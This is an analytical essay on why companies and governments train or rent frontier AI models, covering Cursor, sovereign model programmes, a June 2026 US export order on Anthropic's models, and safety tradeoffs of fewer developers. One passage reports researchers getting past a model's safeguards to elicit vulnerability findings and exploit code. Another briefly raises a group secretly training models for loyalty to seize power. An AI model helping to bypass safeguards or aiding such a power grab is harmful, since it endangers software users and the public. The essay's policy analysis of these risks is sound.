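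These figures come from the seller, so any bias is more likely to favour Grok than Fable. Even with Cursor's data, the joint model did not beat the best general model on Cursor's own benchmark. It might have done worse without the data, but nobody has published a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without that data.

Product data have so far given Cursor a clearer advantage in price than in peak ability. Composer 2.5 came within a few points of the best models on coding tasks for a fraction of the price. This advantage can support a business for years if the company keeps retraining, but it weakens whenever a laboratory releases a small, cheap model that is good at the same work.

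### From a specialised model to a frontier one

A good specialised model can reduce an application company's incentive to train a frontier model. Suppose a company uses 100 trillion tokens and would save $7 per million by running its own frontier model instead of renting one. If it currently rents for all 100 trillion, running its own frontier model would save $700 million. If a specialised model already handles 70 trillion, it would save only $210 million, on the remaining 30 trillion.

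A company that trains a specialised model also learns skills that a frontier project would need. Cursor wrote software for training on thousands of chips and learned to run hundreds of thousands of test environments at once. Specialised training therefore prepares a company for frontier training better than API access does.

By a rough calculation, the next step costs tens of millions of dollars. Cursor said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5 the share was 15%. Kimi K2.5 uses about as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-R1. If it also took about as much computing to train, that would have cost about $5.6 million on the earlier assumptions, and Cursor's own share would be about $17 million for Composer 2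 and $31 million for Composer 2.5. The actual costs were probably higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training.

In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much total computing. By June, the plan was to use ten to twenty times as much computing as earlier Cursor models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. On the same assumptions, that would cost between $370 million and $740 million, excluding failed experiments. The upper figure is close to the earlier estimate for a frontier run at $2 per chip-hour. Cursor's reported revenue was more than $2 billion a year, but much of that went to its suppliers, and it had already complained of being "bottlenecked by compute".

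In July, Cursor presented Grok 4.5 as its first model for more than software engineering, including financial and legal work. Cursor's product suggests why it would want a broader model. A coding agent that works for hours has to read documents, interpret data and understand what a business wants, so a model that knows only code would limit it. With a broader model, Cursor can also sell the same agent to people who do not write software. An application company whose work stays narrow, such as one that sorts insurance claims, would have much less reason to want a broader model.

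Cursor developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceX. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the partners began with a new pre-trained model and then continued its training on Cursor's data. Cursor may therefore have contributed mainly data and later training, with SpaceX, which already had a frontier programme, providing the chips and perhaps much of the pre-training. Musk called Grok 4.5 comparable to Anthropic's Opus models. Quartz (2026) reports that it did not outperform the largest and newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its successor, Grok 4.6, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad index of ability in August, according to the technology site tbreak.

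An existing frontier developer acquired Cursor, a successful application company, along with its data, so no new independent frontier developer emerged. If Cursor had stayed independent, it would probably have kept adapting open-weight models, at least until it could raise the money or find the chips for something larger. A long shortage of good open base models might have given it the best chance of attempting that, by removing the cheaper option.

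Cursor kept buying access to other companies' models after training a frontier model. In early November 2026, about a week before the shutoff date OpenAI had proposed, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, showed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in use alongside Grok 4.7. Programmers still wanted a choice of models, and Cursor could earn money from whichever they picked.

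## Why governments fund national models despite cheap access

Cursor could judge its own models by the money they saved and the customers they attracted. A government that funds a national model, one trained with state support so that the country controls it, wants several benefits that API spending doesn't measure. These are all part of K, the value of control in the condition K + P > C. A government's K can be larger than any company's because the government counts gains and losses across the whole country.

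Suppose that 1,000 companies and public bodies would each lose $5 million if a foreign supplier cut them off, and that the risk of this is 5% a year. Over five years, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Each organisation's expected loss is then about $1.1 million, too little to justify training a model, but their government faces a combined expected loss of $1.1 billion. A national model would prevent only part of that loss, because many of the organisations could switch to an open-weight model. If switching avoided four-fifths of the losses, the national model would be worth at most a further $0.2 billion as insurance.

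Governments want control over sensitive data such as tax files, health records and military plans. Text sent to an API leaves the customer's computers, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities with a warrant can obtain data that American companies store abroad. A government can avoid this by running an open-weight model in its own data centre.

Language coverage depends more on pre-training. Most of the text that developers collect is in English and a few other large languages, so models have less Telugu or Estonian to learn from. They may also split those languages into more tokens, and a sentence that takes twice as many tokens costs twice as much to process through an API. A government can supply court records, broadcasts and library collections that private developers can't easily get. It could add them to an existing model through continued pre-training, as Cursor did with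 code, for much less than it would cost to train a new model from scratch.

A national model project builds domestic skills that are harder to get any other way. Engineers learn to run large training projects by working on them. When they change jobs, the company that paid for the project loses the benefit of what they learned, but the country keeps it as long as they stay there.

A national model can also improve a country's bargaining position, even if few people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values access to the best foreign models at $5 billion a year and free open-weight models at $3 billion. The supplier, or the supplier's government, could demand up to $2 billion a year in higher prices or political concessions before the country would do better to switch to the open-weight models. If the country had a national model worth $4 billion a year, the supplier could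 demand only up to $1 billion. A state might therefore keep paying for a model that is worse than the one it rents.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Formally, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions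 on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's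 own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5 but did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Customers could use Fable again on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its international partners.

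Foreign customers lost less than they would have in a general cut-off, since they had had Fable for three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports the view of Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian cybersecurity company Sequretek, that losing Fable would hardly matter but losing Mythos was a setback. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) similarly describes allies whose cyber defences suffered from the loss. A national model would have helped them only if it was better at cyber defence than the older American models still on sale. A country therefore needs a frontier model to insure against losing the newest American one, but a decent model, perhaps adapted from open weights, would be enough to insure against losing access to all of them.

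The way the government acted probably worried other countries more than the 19 days did. Anthropic gave Windsurf a few days' notice before cutting its capacity, but this order took effect at once. Kessler testified that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. An ally would normally complain to the State Department, so the order could go out before anyone responsible for relations with that ally had commented.

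The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, and applied it to foreigners everywhere. American export rules have also treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope, and a customer who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. But a foreign government could hardly count on such a challenge succeeding, especially when Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models.

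### Reactions and budgets

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the order a further reason for Europe to strengthen its own technology. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, wanted Europe to invest more, and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders demanded Fable back while urging the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects these and other statements, including a complaint from the British MP Al Carns that UK hospitals had been piloting the model. Those pilots could have lasted three days at most.

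None of these statements committed any money, and several came from candidates in France's 2027 presidential election. Europe was also trying to depend less on American technology before the order. The Commission had presented its plans for technological sovereignty a week earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which relays a Politico article.

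Budgets are a better test of what governments want, and most of the programmes that people now cite as responses to the order had begun before it:

| Programme | Began before June 2026? | Is dependence a stated reason? | Does it aim at a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's support for Cohere | Yes, in December 2024 | Yes, it came under a "sovereign" computing strategy | Not explicitly |
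| Korea's national foundation model project | Yes, in June 2025 | Yes, in its official name | Close to it, at 95% of the best models' performance |
| India's AI Mission 2.0 | Yes, officials were already planning a larger budget | Yes | Partly, since it also funds small models |
| Korea's frontier project | No, the minister announced it in July 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Canada's first commitment was up to C$240 million to help Cohere buy computing power in the country. That would pay for less than a third of the illustrative frontier run at 2026 prices, so it makes more sense as support for a domestic company that sells models to businesses than as funding for a frontier model.

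The order affected India more directly than most countries, because India had joined Anthropic's cyber defence programme only weeks before. Das and Aryan report that the government already wanted more start-ups to work on foundation models and small language models, so that India would not depend completely on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Indian developers had launched four foundation models under the government's programme earlier in the year. A senior official responded to the order by seeking renewed access through diplomacy and noting that Anthropic would lose revenue. India was pursuing both access and its own models, which makes sense if the models are partly a way to get better access.

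### Korea's frontier project

South Korea is the closest example of a government deciding to train a frontier model after seeing what dependence could mean. In its earlier project, Korean companies competed for a prize that included government-owned chips. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, proposed spending more than 3.5 trillion won on a separate frontier model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. By September the figure was 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026) reports Bae's argument that Korea needs such a model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations.

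Officials give an explanation that predates the June order, though the dates also fit the order. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said the gap between Korean and leading models had widened since Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. His ministry discussed a response in May and June with about ten experts from major AI companies, some of which presumably stood to gain from a larger programme. The order may have strengthened the case during those talks. Most countries couldn't buy Mythos in April, so the officials' explanation also involves restricted access as well as a gap in capability.

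Korea's government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The chip budget comes to about $290,000 a chip, so it probably also covers servers, networking and other equipment. To finish the illustrative frontier run of 347 million H100-hours in 90 days, each chip would have to do the work of sixteen H100s. To finish it in a year, each would have to do the work of only four, which a chip two generations newer should be able to do, but frontier models will have advanced by then.

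Participating companies have to match the government's investment. If they match it in full, the project will have about $7 billion, less than Anthropic's estimated spending on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Korea would have to use its money far more efficiently than Anthropic, or focus on catching up with published methods.

Officials have described the target differently. President Lee Jae Myung told the National Assembly in November that the model should have the best performance in the world, according to Al Bayan's *كوريا الجنوبية تقر أكبر ميزانية في تاريخها بـ 610 مليارات دولار*. Nam describes the aim as a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones. The second target is more realistic and a better guide to what Korea is buying. Korean companies can already download those Chinese models for free. If the government is willing to spend $3.5 billion to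 match free models, a further cut in API prices is unlikely to change its decision.

Price still matters to the private partners, though. The state is buying equity and hopes to share the returns with the public, so the new company will presumably have to sell access and compete with cheap American and Chinese models. A government may accept a poor return for the sake of national security, but private investors have no such reason to, so their willingness to match the public money will test whether the project makes commercial sense.

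The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It gives the science ministry the 9.4 trillion won it requested for AI, including 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The Assembly therefore appears to have kept almost all of the frontier project's funding. Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* reports that the ministry plans to choose a lead developer by tender, perhaps in February, and start in March 2027.

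Even a successful project would leave Korea dependent on American companies for chips. The United States could not easily disable chips that Nvidia had already delivered, so Korea could keep running its finished model. But Korea would need more chips to train a successor, and American export controls cover advanced chips much more clearly than they cover API access.

### Selling access to other governments

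The United States also encourages other countries to use its AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for sale abroad, and the government can help finance those it selects. The order's stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries, in practice mainly China. It does not mention discouraging allies from training their own models.

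Such packages could discourage independent training anyway, if they come with dependable access to a frontier model. But a package that includes a data centre in the buyer's country also provides some of the means to train. The American programme looks more like a response mainly to Chinese competition than an attempt to discourage independent training, because a government with the latter aim would sell the use of models but not the chips.

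Reliability may be worth more to the buyer than a discount. In the earlier example, 1,000 organisations stood to lose a combined $5 billion if a foreign supplier cut them off. Lowering the yearly risk of a cutoff from 5% to 1% would reduce the expected loss over five years from $1.1 billion to $0.2 billion. If the same organisations spent $1 billion on access over those years, a 20% price cut would save them only $0.2 billion.

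The June order made that kind of assurance less convincing. It came from the Commerce Department, which also runs the export programme, and a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI would not have protected a customer against it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request but objected to making such a process the long-term default. A foreign buyer would want a commitment from the American government itself, with some consequence for breaking it.

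Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't believe Europe can develop models to compete with Mythos or Fable. He told the Science Media Center that Europe should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, and back those contracts with credible threats over trade. Leicht's proposed trade of cheap energy for guaranteed access would work the same way. If the United States would lose something valuable by cutting off a partner, the partner has less need of its own model as insurance.

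### Assured supply of nuclear fuel

Governments have tried before to discourage others from acquiring a technology by promising them its product. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235. The machines that do this can also enrich uranium to the roughly 90% used in weapons, so countries that had the machines wanted others to buy fuel instead of making it.

Early suppliers of enriched uranium were not very reliable. In 1974 the United States, then the main supplier to non-communist countries, stopped accepting new enrichment orders because it had already committed all its capacity. The next year Brazil agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. The United States also agreed in 1963 to fuel India's power station at Tarapur, but ended shipments after India tested a nuclear device and Congress tightened the export law. France took over the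 fuel supply in the early 1980s.

Later schemes tried to protect customers from a supplier's politics. In 2010 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium, funded by several governments and the investor Warren Buffett. Since 2019 the reserve has held 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country that loses its normal supply for political reasons can buy from the reserve at the market price if it meets the IAEA's conditions. The country does not have to give up enrichment, because many developing countries had objected to that requirement. No country drew on the reserve in its first years. The commercial market may have worked well, or the reserve may have been too small to affect anyone's plans.

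Countries have responded differently to offers of nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and runs its reactors on imported fuel. Iran kept enriching uranium even though Russia supplied fuel for its power station at Bushehr. Iran wanted the technology for itself, and its officials have also cited its experience with the European enrichment company Eurodif as a reason not to trust foreign suppliers. Iran bought a stake in Eurodif in the 1970s but never received any enriched uranium from it.

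About thirty countries generate nuclear power, but only around a dozen enrich uranium. Dependable fuel supply probably explains part of the difference. Enrichment is also expensive, and suppliers tightly restrict the equipment, so many of the other countries might not have built enrichment plants anyway. The cases suggest that assured supply best discourages enrichment in countries that only want electricity, and that a supplier who withdraws it can push customers toward other sources.

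AI access is in some ways harder to assure than nuclear fuel. A reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel, which gives its owner time to find another supplier, while an API customer who is cut off loses the service at once. The reserve uranium in Kazakhstan will also be as useful in ten years as it is now, but a reserve copy of a frontier model would be out of date within months unless the laboratory kept replacing it.

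A neutral body could still hold copies of the weights and run them for countries that lost access. The developer would have to trust that body to prevent theft, and might need an American licence to hand over the weights. Harvard Law Review doubts the June order only as it applies to customers who just use a model. It says that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release under export law. The reserve would therefore probably need the consent of the US government, which is also the government most likely to interrupt supply.

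### Access as a bargain

If assured access has value, a country that provides it can ask for something in return. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their paper on international benefit sharing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), list stronger partnerships on AI governance as one reason for sharing. For example, a government might accept common safety rules or inspections of large data centres in exchange for assured access to frontier models.

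By Gallini's logic, countries that could afford to train a frontier model would get the best terms. Other countries would give up nothing by promising not to train, though they could still offer energy, land for data centres or support for common rules. Starting a national programme would therefore be a way to get a better offer, and some governments may fund models partly in the hope of being paid to stop.

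Monitoring such a deal would be difficult too. Nuclear inspectors look for specialised equipment and materials, but the chips that serve a country's hospitals and banks could also train a model. Limits on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a general promise, since a frontier run uses many chips for weeks, though distillation and better methods would gradually reduce the number of chips needed.

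### National control without a frontier model

Some advocates of digital sovereignty think a country can have it without its own general-purpose frontier model. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty as being able to use critical technology even during geopolitical conflicts, and does not think it requires self-sufficiency. By that definition, a tax office that runs an adapted open-weight model on domestic servers already has considerable digital sovereignty, as does a hospital system that can switch between American, European and Chinese suppliers within a day.

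Korea now funds this approach alongside its frontier project. The two finalists in its older competition can either join the frontier effort or adapt their models for particular industries, and the government still plans to give each of them 1,000 chips for 2027. India's interest in small language models is similar. A modest budget can pay for a model that answers farmers' questions in their own languages, because it doesn't need to be the best in the world at finding software flaws.

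Most of these cheaper options depend on somebody else publishing good weights. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing them, and argued that Europe needs several providers of its own. Several governments could also jointly fund an open-weight base model and each adapt it. If ten countries split the $1.8 billion estimated earlier for one frontier model, each would pay $180 million, less than the Korean government plans to spend on training data. They would still have to agree on which country hosts the chips and what happens if one of them falls out with the rest.

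## What fewer independent developers would mean for safety and power

If cheap access persuaded some governments and companies to rent frontier models instead of training their own, the world would have fewer developers but at least as many users. Ten countries, for example, would add one developer to the world's total if they shared a national model, and none if they rented from American laboratories. People who study AI risk disagree about whether that shift would make the world safer.

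### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the number of capable developers tends to grow. A developer turns money into computing power and computing power into a model's performance. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so both steps become more efficient. If i is the sum spent on computing for training, performance is

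p = f(i),

where f rises over time for any given i. One consequence is what they call the access effect, in which the same performance costs less each year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. The other is the performance effect, in which the same money buys a better model each year. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead, and they are the first to meet each new capability, including dangerous ones.

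The basic version of this theory assumes that developers spend a constant amount, benefit equally from new methods and use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax the first two assumptions by noting that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep many methods secret, which widens their lead. On the assumption that developers use only their own models, they mention APIs but do not work out how access affects the number of developers.

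In a hypothetical example, training a model to a given capability costs $1 billion in the first year, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. If nobody sells access, every organisation that wants the capability trains its own model once it can afford to. If access is on sale, four in five of the organisations that would have trained after the first year rent access instead.

| Year | Cost of reaching the capability | Developers if nobody sells access | Developers if access is on sale |
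|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | $333 million | 15 | 7 |
| 3 | $111 million | 50 | 14 |
| 4 | $37 million | 150 | 34 |

API access lets thousands of customers use the capability from the first year, but by the fourth year there are 116 fewer developers than there would have been without it. None of the 29 newcomers is at the frontier. If the original five still spend $1 billion each, they are by then training models that would have cost $27 billion at the start.

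Cheap access would therefore reduce the number of followers more than the number of leaders. That matters more for the spread of dangerous capabilities than for competition at the frontier, since each follower is another organisation that could misuse a model or lose control of it. Open-weight releases undo much of this effect, because they spread the same capabilities with nobody monitoring their use.

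### Arguments for fewer developers

Competing developers have a reason to hurry and to neglect safety. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case in which Western countries merge all their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). It argues that a merger would end the race between Western companies, but that this would probably not be a large gain, because teams inside the project might still race and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research. A merger might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling computing power, which would leave more time to slow down later, or it might lead China to merge its own projects.

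Cheap API access would reduce racing between developers much less than a merger would, because it discourages newcomers while the existing leaders go on competing.

The argument about agreements applies more directly. If models became too dangerous to develop further, laboratories might agree to pause, but Pilz and colleagues think a pause would probably work only while few actors had the dangerous capability. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them joined would be 59% with five developers and 12% with twenty. These figures are only illustrative, because real developers would watch one another before deciding. A government would also find it easier to inspect five companies than twenty. Pilz and colleagues add that falling costs make it more likely that somebody eventually builds a model nobody can control, even if the leaders recognise the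 danger and hold back.

The monitoring and use controls that Shevlane describes also work only on customers who rent access to a model, since an organisation with its own model has no supplier monitoring it. If fewer developers were following the leader, more time would pass between the leader discovering a dangerous capability and careless or malicious people gaining access to it. Pilz and colleagues want governments and laboratories to use that time to prepare, for instance by having the strongest models find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

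### Arguments for more developers

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to recognise misconduct and a reason to expose it. The project could keep its best models for itself, since no rival would be selling something similar. It would probably work more closely with the US government, so neither would be much of a check on the other. In the worst case, a small group could use the models to seize power, perhaps after secretly training them to be loyal to the group. Forethought calls the overall balance very uncertain.

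Access is cheap partly because several laboratories sell it. If low prices deterred so many developers from training their own models that only one or two sellers remained, those sellers could raise prices, and training would become more attractive again. But this correction would be weak, because even at the higher price in the earlier example, the break-even volume was more than almost any customer uses. By then training might also cost more, and the people who could have started a competitor might be working for the leading laboratories.

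The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* warns that when thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw or bias affects all of them. Suppose five employers each use a different hiring tool, and each tool wrongly rejects one good candidate in five. If the errors are unrelated, all five employers reject only about 3 good candidates in 10,000, compared with 2,000 if they use the same tool. The essay also warns that a small group of providers would decide what millions of people may say to a chatbot and would influence their opinions.

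Several independent API sellers would reduce these shared failures, whereas a hundred companies that adapted the same free Qwen model might share many of its flaws. Variety among the models people use helps most, and counting companies with "their own model" can overstate that variety. Renting also creates a risk that all of a model's customers lose access at once, as every Fable customer in the world did after the June 2026 export order.

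The risk of model weights being stolen doesn't clearly favor having fewer developers or more. According to Forethought, a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for security, but would also attract more determined attacks. It expects merging projects to help more against ordinary thieves than against China.

The arguments on both sides are most persuasive about a world with one developer, which cheap access is unlikely to bring about by itself. If cheap access prevents a sixth or seventh laboratory from emerging, the world loses some outside expertise and customers lose some bargaining power, but the group to supervise is slightly smaller. The harm would grow as the number of developers fell, because customers would have no alternative once only one seller remained.

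### How customers finance the leaders

The safety argument for fewer developers assumes that the remaining ones do not speed up. But when a company rents a model instead of training its own, it also helps fund a competitor's next model. In the earlier example, an application company's $1 billion API bill would leave the seller $700 million after running costs, enough to pay for most of a final training run.

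MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from token use and less from subscriptions. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months at $33.24 billion, compared with $4.59 billion for all of 2025. Over the same nine months, spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 56% of revenue. This spending covers serving customers as well as training, so the share that went into new models is unknown.

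Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but much of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and derivatives. The operating result is a better guide to what the company spent on AI. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it then returned to an operating loss, which means it spent more than its customers paid.

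Revenue is only one source of finance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest laboratories plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits. Mint reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. But investors and suppliers presumably commit these sums because they expect revenue to keep growing, so a dollar from a customer may bring in several from elsewhere, and slower growth may reduce that outside funding. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about 147% from the first quarter to the second and by 46% in the third. Understanding AI warns that if growth slows much further, the company could struggle to meet its commitments.

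The price of API access matters here as well as its availability. A price cut leaves the seller less to spend on training unless use grows enough to make up for it. Price wars between laboratories could therefore slow the leaders and also discourage entrants. So far, use has grown so fast that revenue has risen despite the cuts.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. If revenue largely determined who could pay to train the next model, the two American companies would pull further ahead each year, though Chinese state support and published methods offset some of that advantage.

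There could be fewer developers, but each could reach dangerous capabilities sooner. A longer delay before followers catch up would do less for safety if the leaders developed the next dangerous capability in the meantime. Large commitments to buy chips also weaken the argument for monitoring at the API, because a laboratory that needs token revenue to pay for those chips has a reason to be lenient with profitable customers.

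### Counting developers and models

Epoch AI counts five laboratories at the frontier in late 2025, measured by computing power. OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, SpaceXAI was probably fifth, and the position of Meta's laboratory was uncertain. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Enough chips therefore exist for another frontier developer, although their owners presumably have other uses for most of them.

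Regulators more often count models than developers, and they sort models by the number of operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass these thresholds. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 40% of it, later 30%, would go to training models for release. They then divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took roughly 90%. Running this simulation 1,000 times gave a median and a 90% interval for the total number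 of models released by the end of each year:

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The two medians are close, but both teams used the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

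Only the beginning of the forecast can be checked. Epoch AI has listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The confirmed total had already reached the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. Developers would have had to release 12 more in about six months to reach the median, which was plausible because six had appeared in two months that spring. The list does not extend to 2026, the first year in which the forecasts for the higher threshold can be seriously tested.

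Later counts may also be less reliable. Many developers no longer disclose how they train their models, so Epoch AI infers the number of training operations from test scores or from the developer's resources. Its estimates from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put many models on the wrong side of a threshold.

Even an accurate count of models might not reveal a fall in the number of developers. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The totals are also cumulative, so they still include two models from Inflection, which lost many of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Kumar and Manning name Inflection as one of the newcomers that led them to expect more developers at the largest scale, and they built that expectation into the simulation. A rising forecast is therefore not evidence against the claim that cheap access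 has discouraged independent training.

A model can also pass the European threshold and still be far from the frontier. By the earlier method, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $16 million at the contract price of March 2026, a fiftieth of the cost of the example frontier run. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest so far is a better measure of the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect this number to stay at about 14 to 16 a year through 2028, which five developers could reach by releasing three models each. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep up the highest level of investment, and about three models a year come near the frontier.

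### Policies and the incentive to train

Governments can influence the number of developers deliberately, but most policies that do so also change how much money the leaders earn. The likely directions follow from the condition K + P > C and the allowance for losing access:

| Policy | Independent training | Leaders' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Less | Higher |
| Non-discrimination rules | Depends on what they cover | Probably higher |
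| Public computing power | More, mostly below the frontier | Little change |
| Restricted access | More, among the few able to train | Lower |
| Licences for training | Less | Higher |

A guarantee of access removes the fear of being cut off. That fear was too small to change the application company's decision in the earlier example, but the expected losses from a cutoff add up across a whole country. Guarantees would therefore probably discourage governments from training their own models more than they would discourage companies. They would also reduce the harm from dependence, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants few developers but worries about the power those developers would hold.

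Non-discrimination rules would require a laboratory to serve competitors on the same terms as other customers. Such a rule might have barred OpenAI from threatening to leave Cursor because of its new owner. It would make renting safer for the companies most able to train their own models, which would weaken one of their reasons to train. But it would also forbid the private discounts that Gallini's theory predicts for potential rivals. If the rule also covered the use of outputs, so that laboratories could no longer prohibit customers from training competing models on them, it would lower C and encourage followers. Laboratories would still need to refuse dangerous customers, and a regulator would have to judge whether a refusal was about safety or competition.

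Publicly funded computing power lowers the cost of training directly. The House committees that investigated Chinese models want it for American open-weight developers. A grant of $50 million would pay for a final training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but only a sixteenth of the frontier example. A programme of that size would train people who could examine the leading developers' claims without adding another competitor at the frontier. Paying for a frontier model, as Korea plans to, adds a competitor as well as expertise. The government could also make safety tests a condition of the grant.

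Restricting access has nearly the opposite effects of guaranteeing it. A restriction can keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, and it reduces the revenue available for the next model. But it also gives capable outsiders a reason to build their own, though only a weak one if the restriction is brief.

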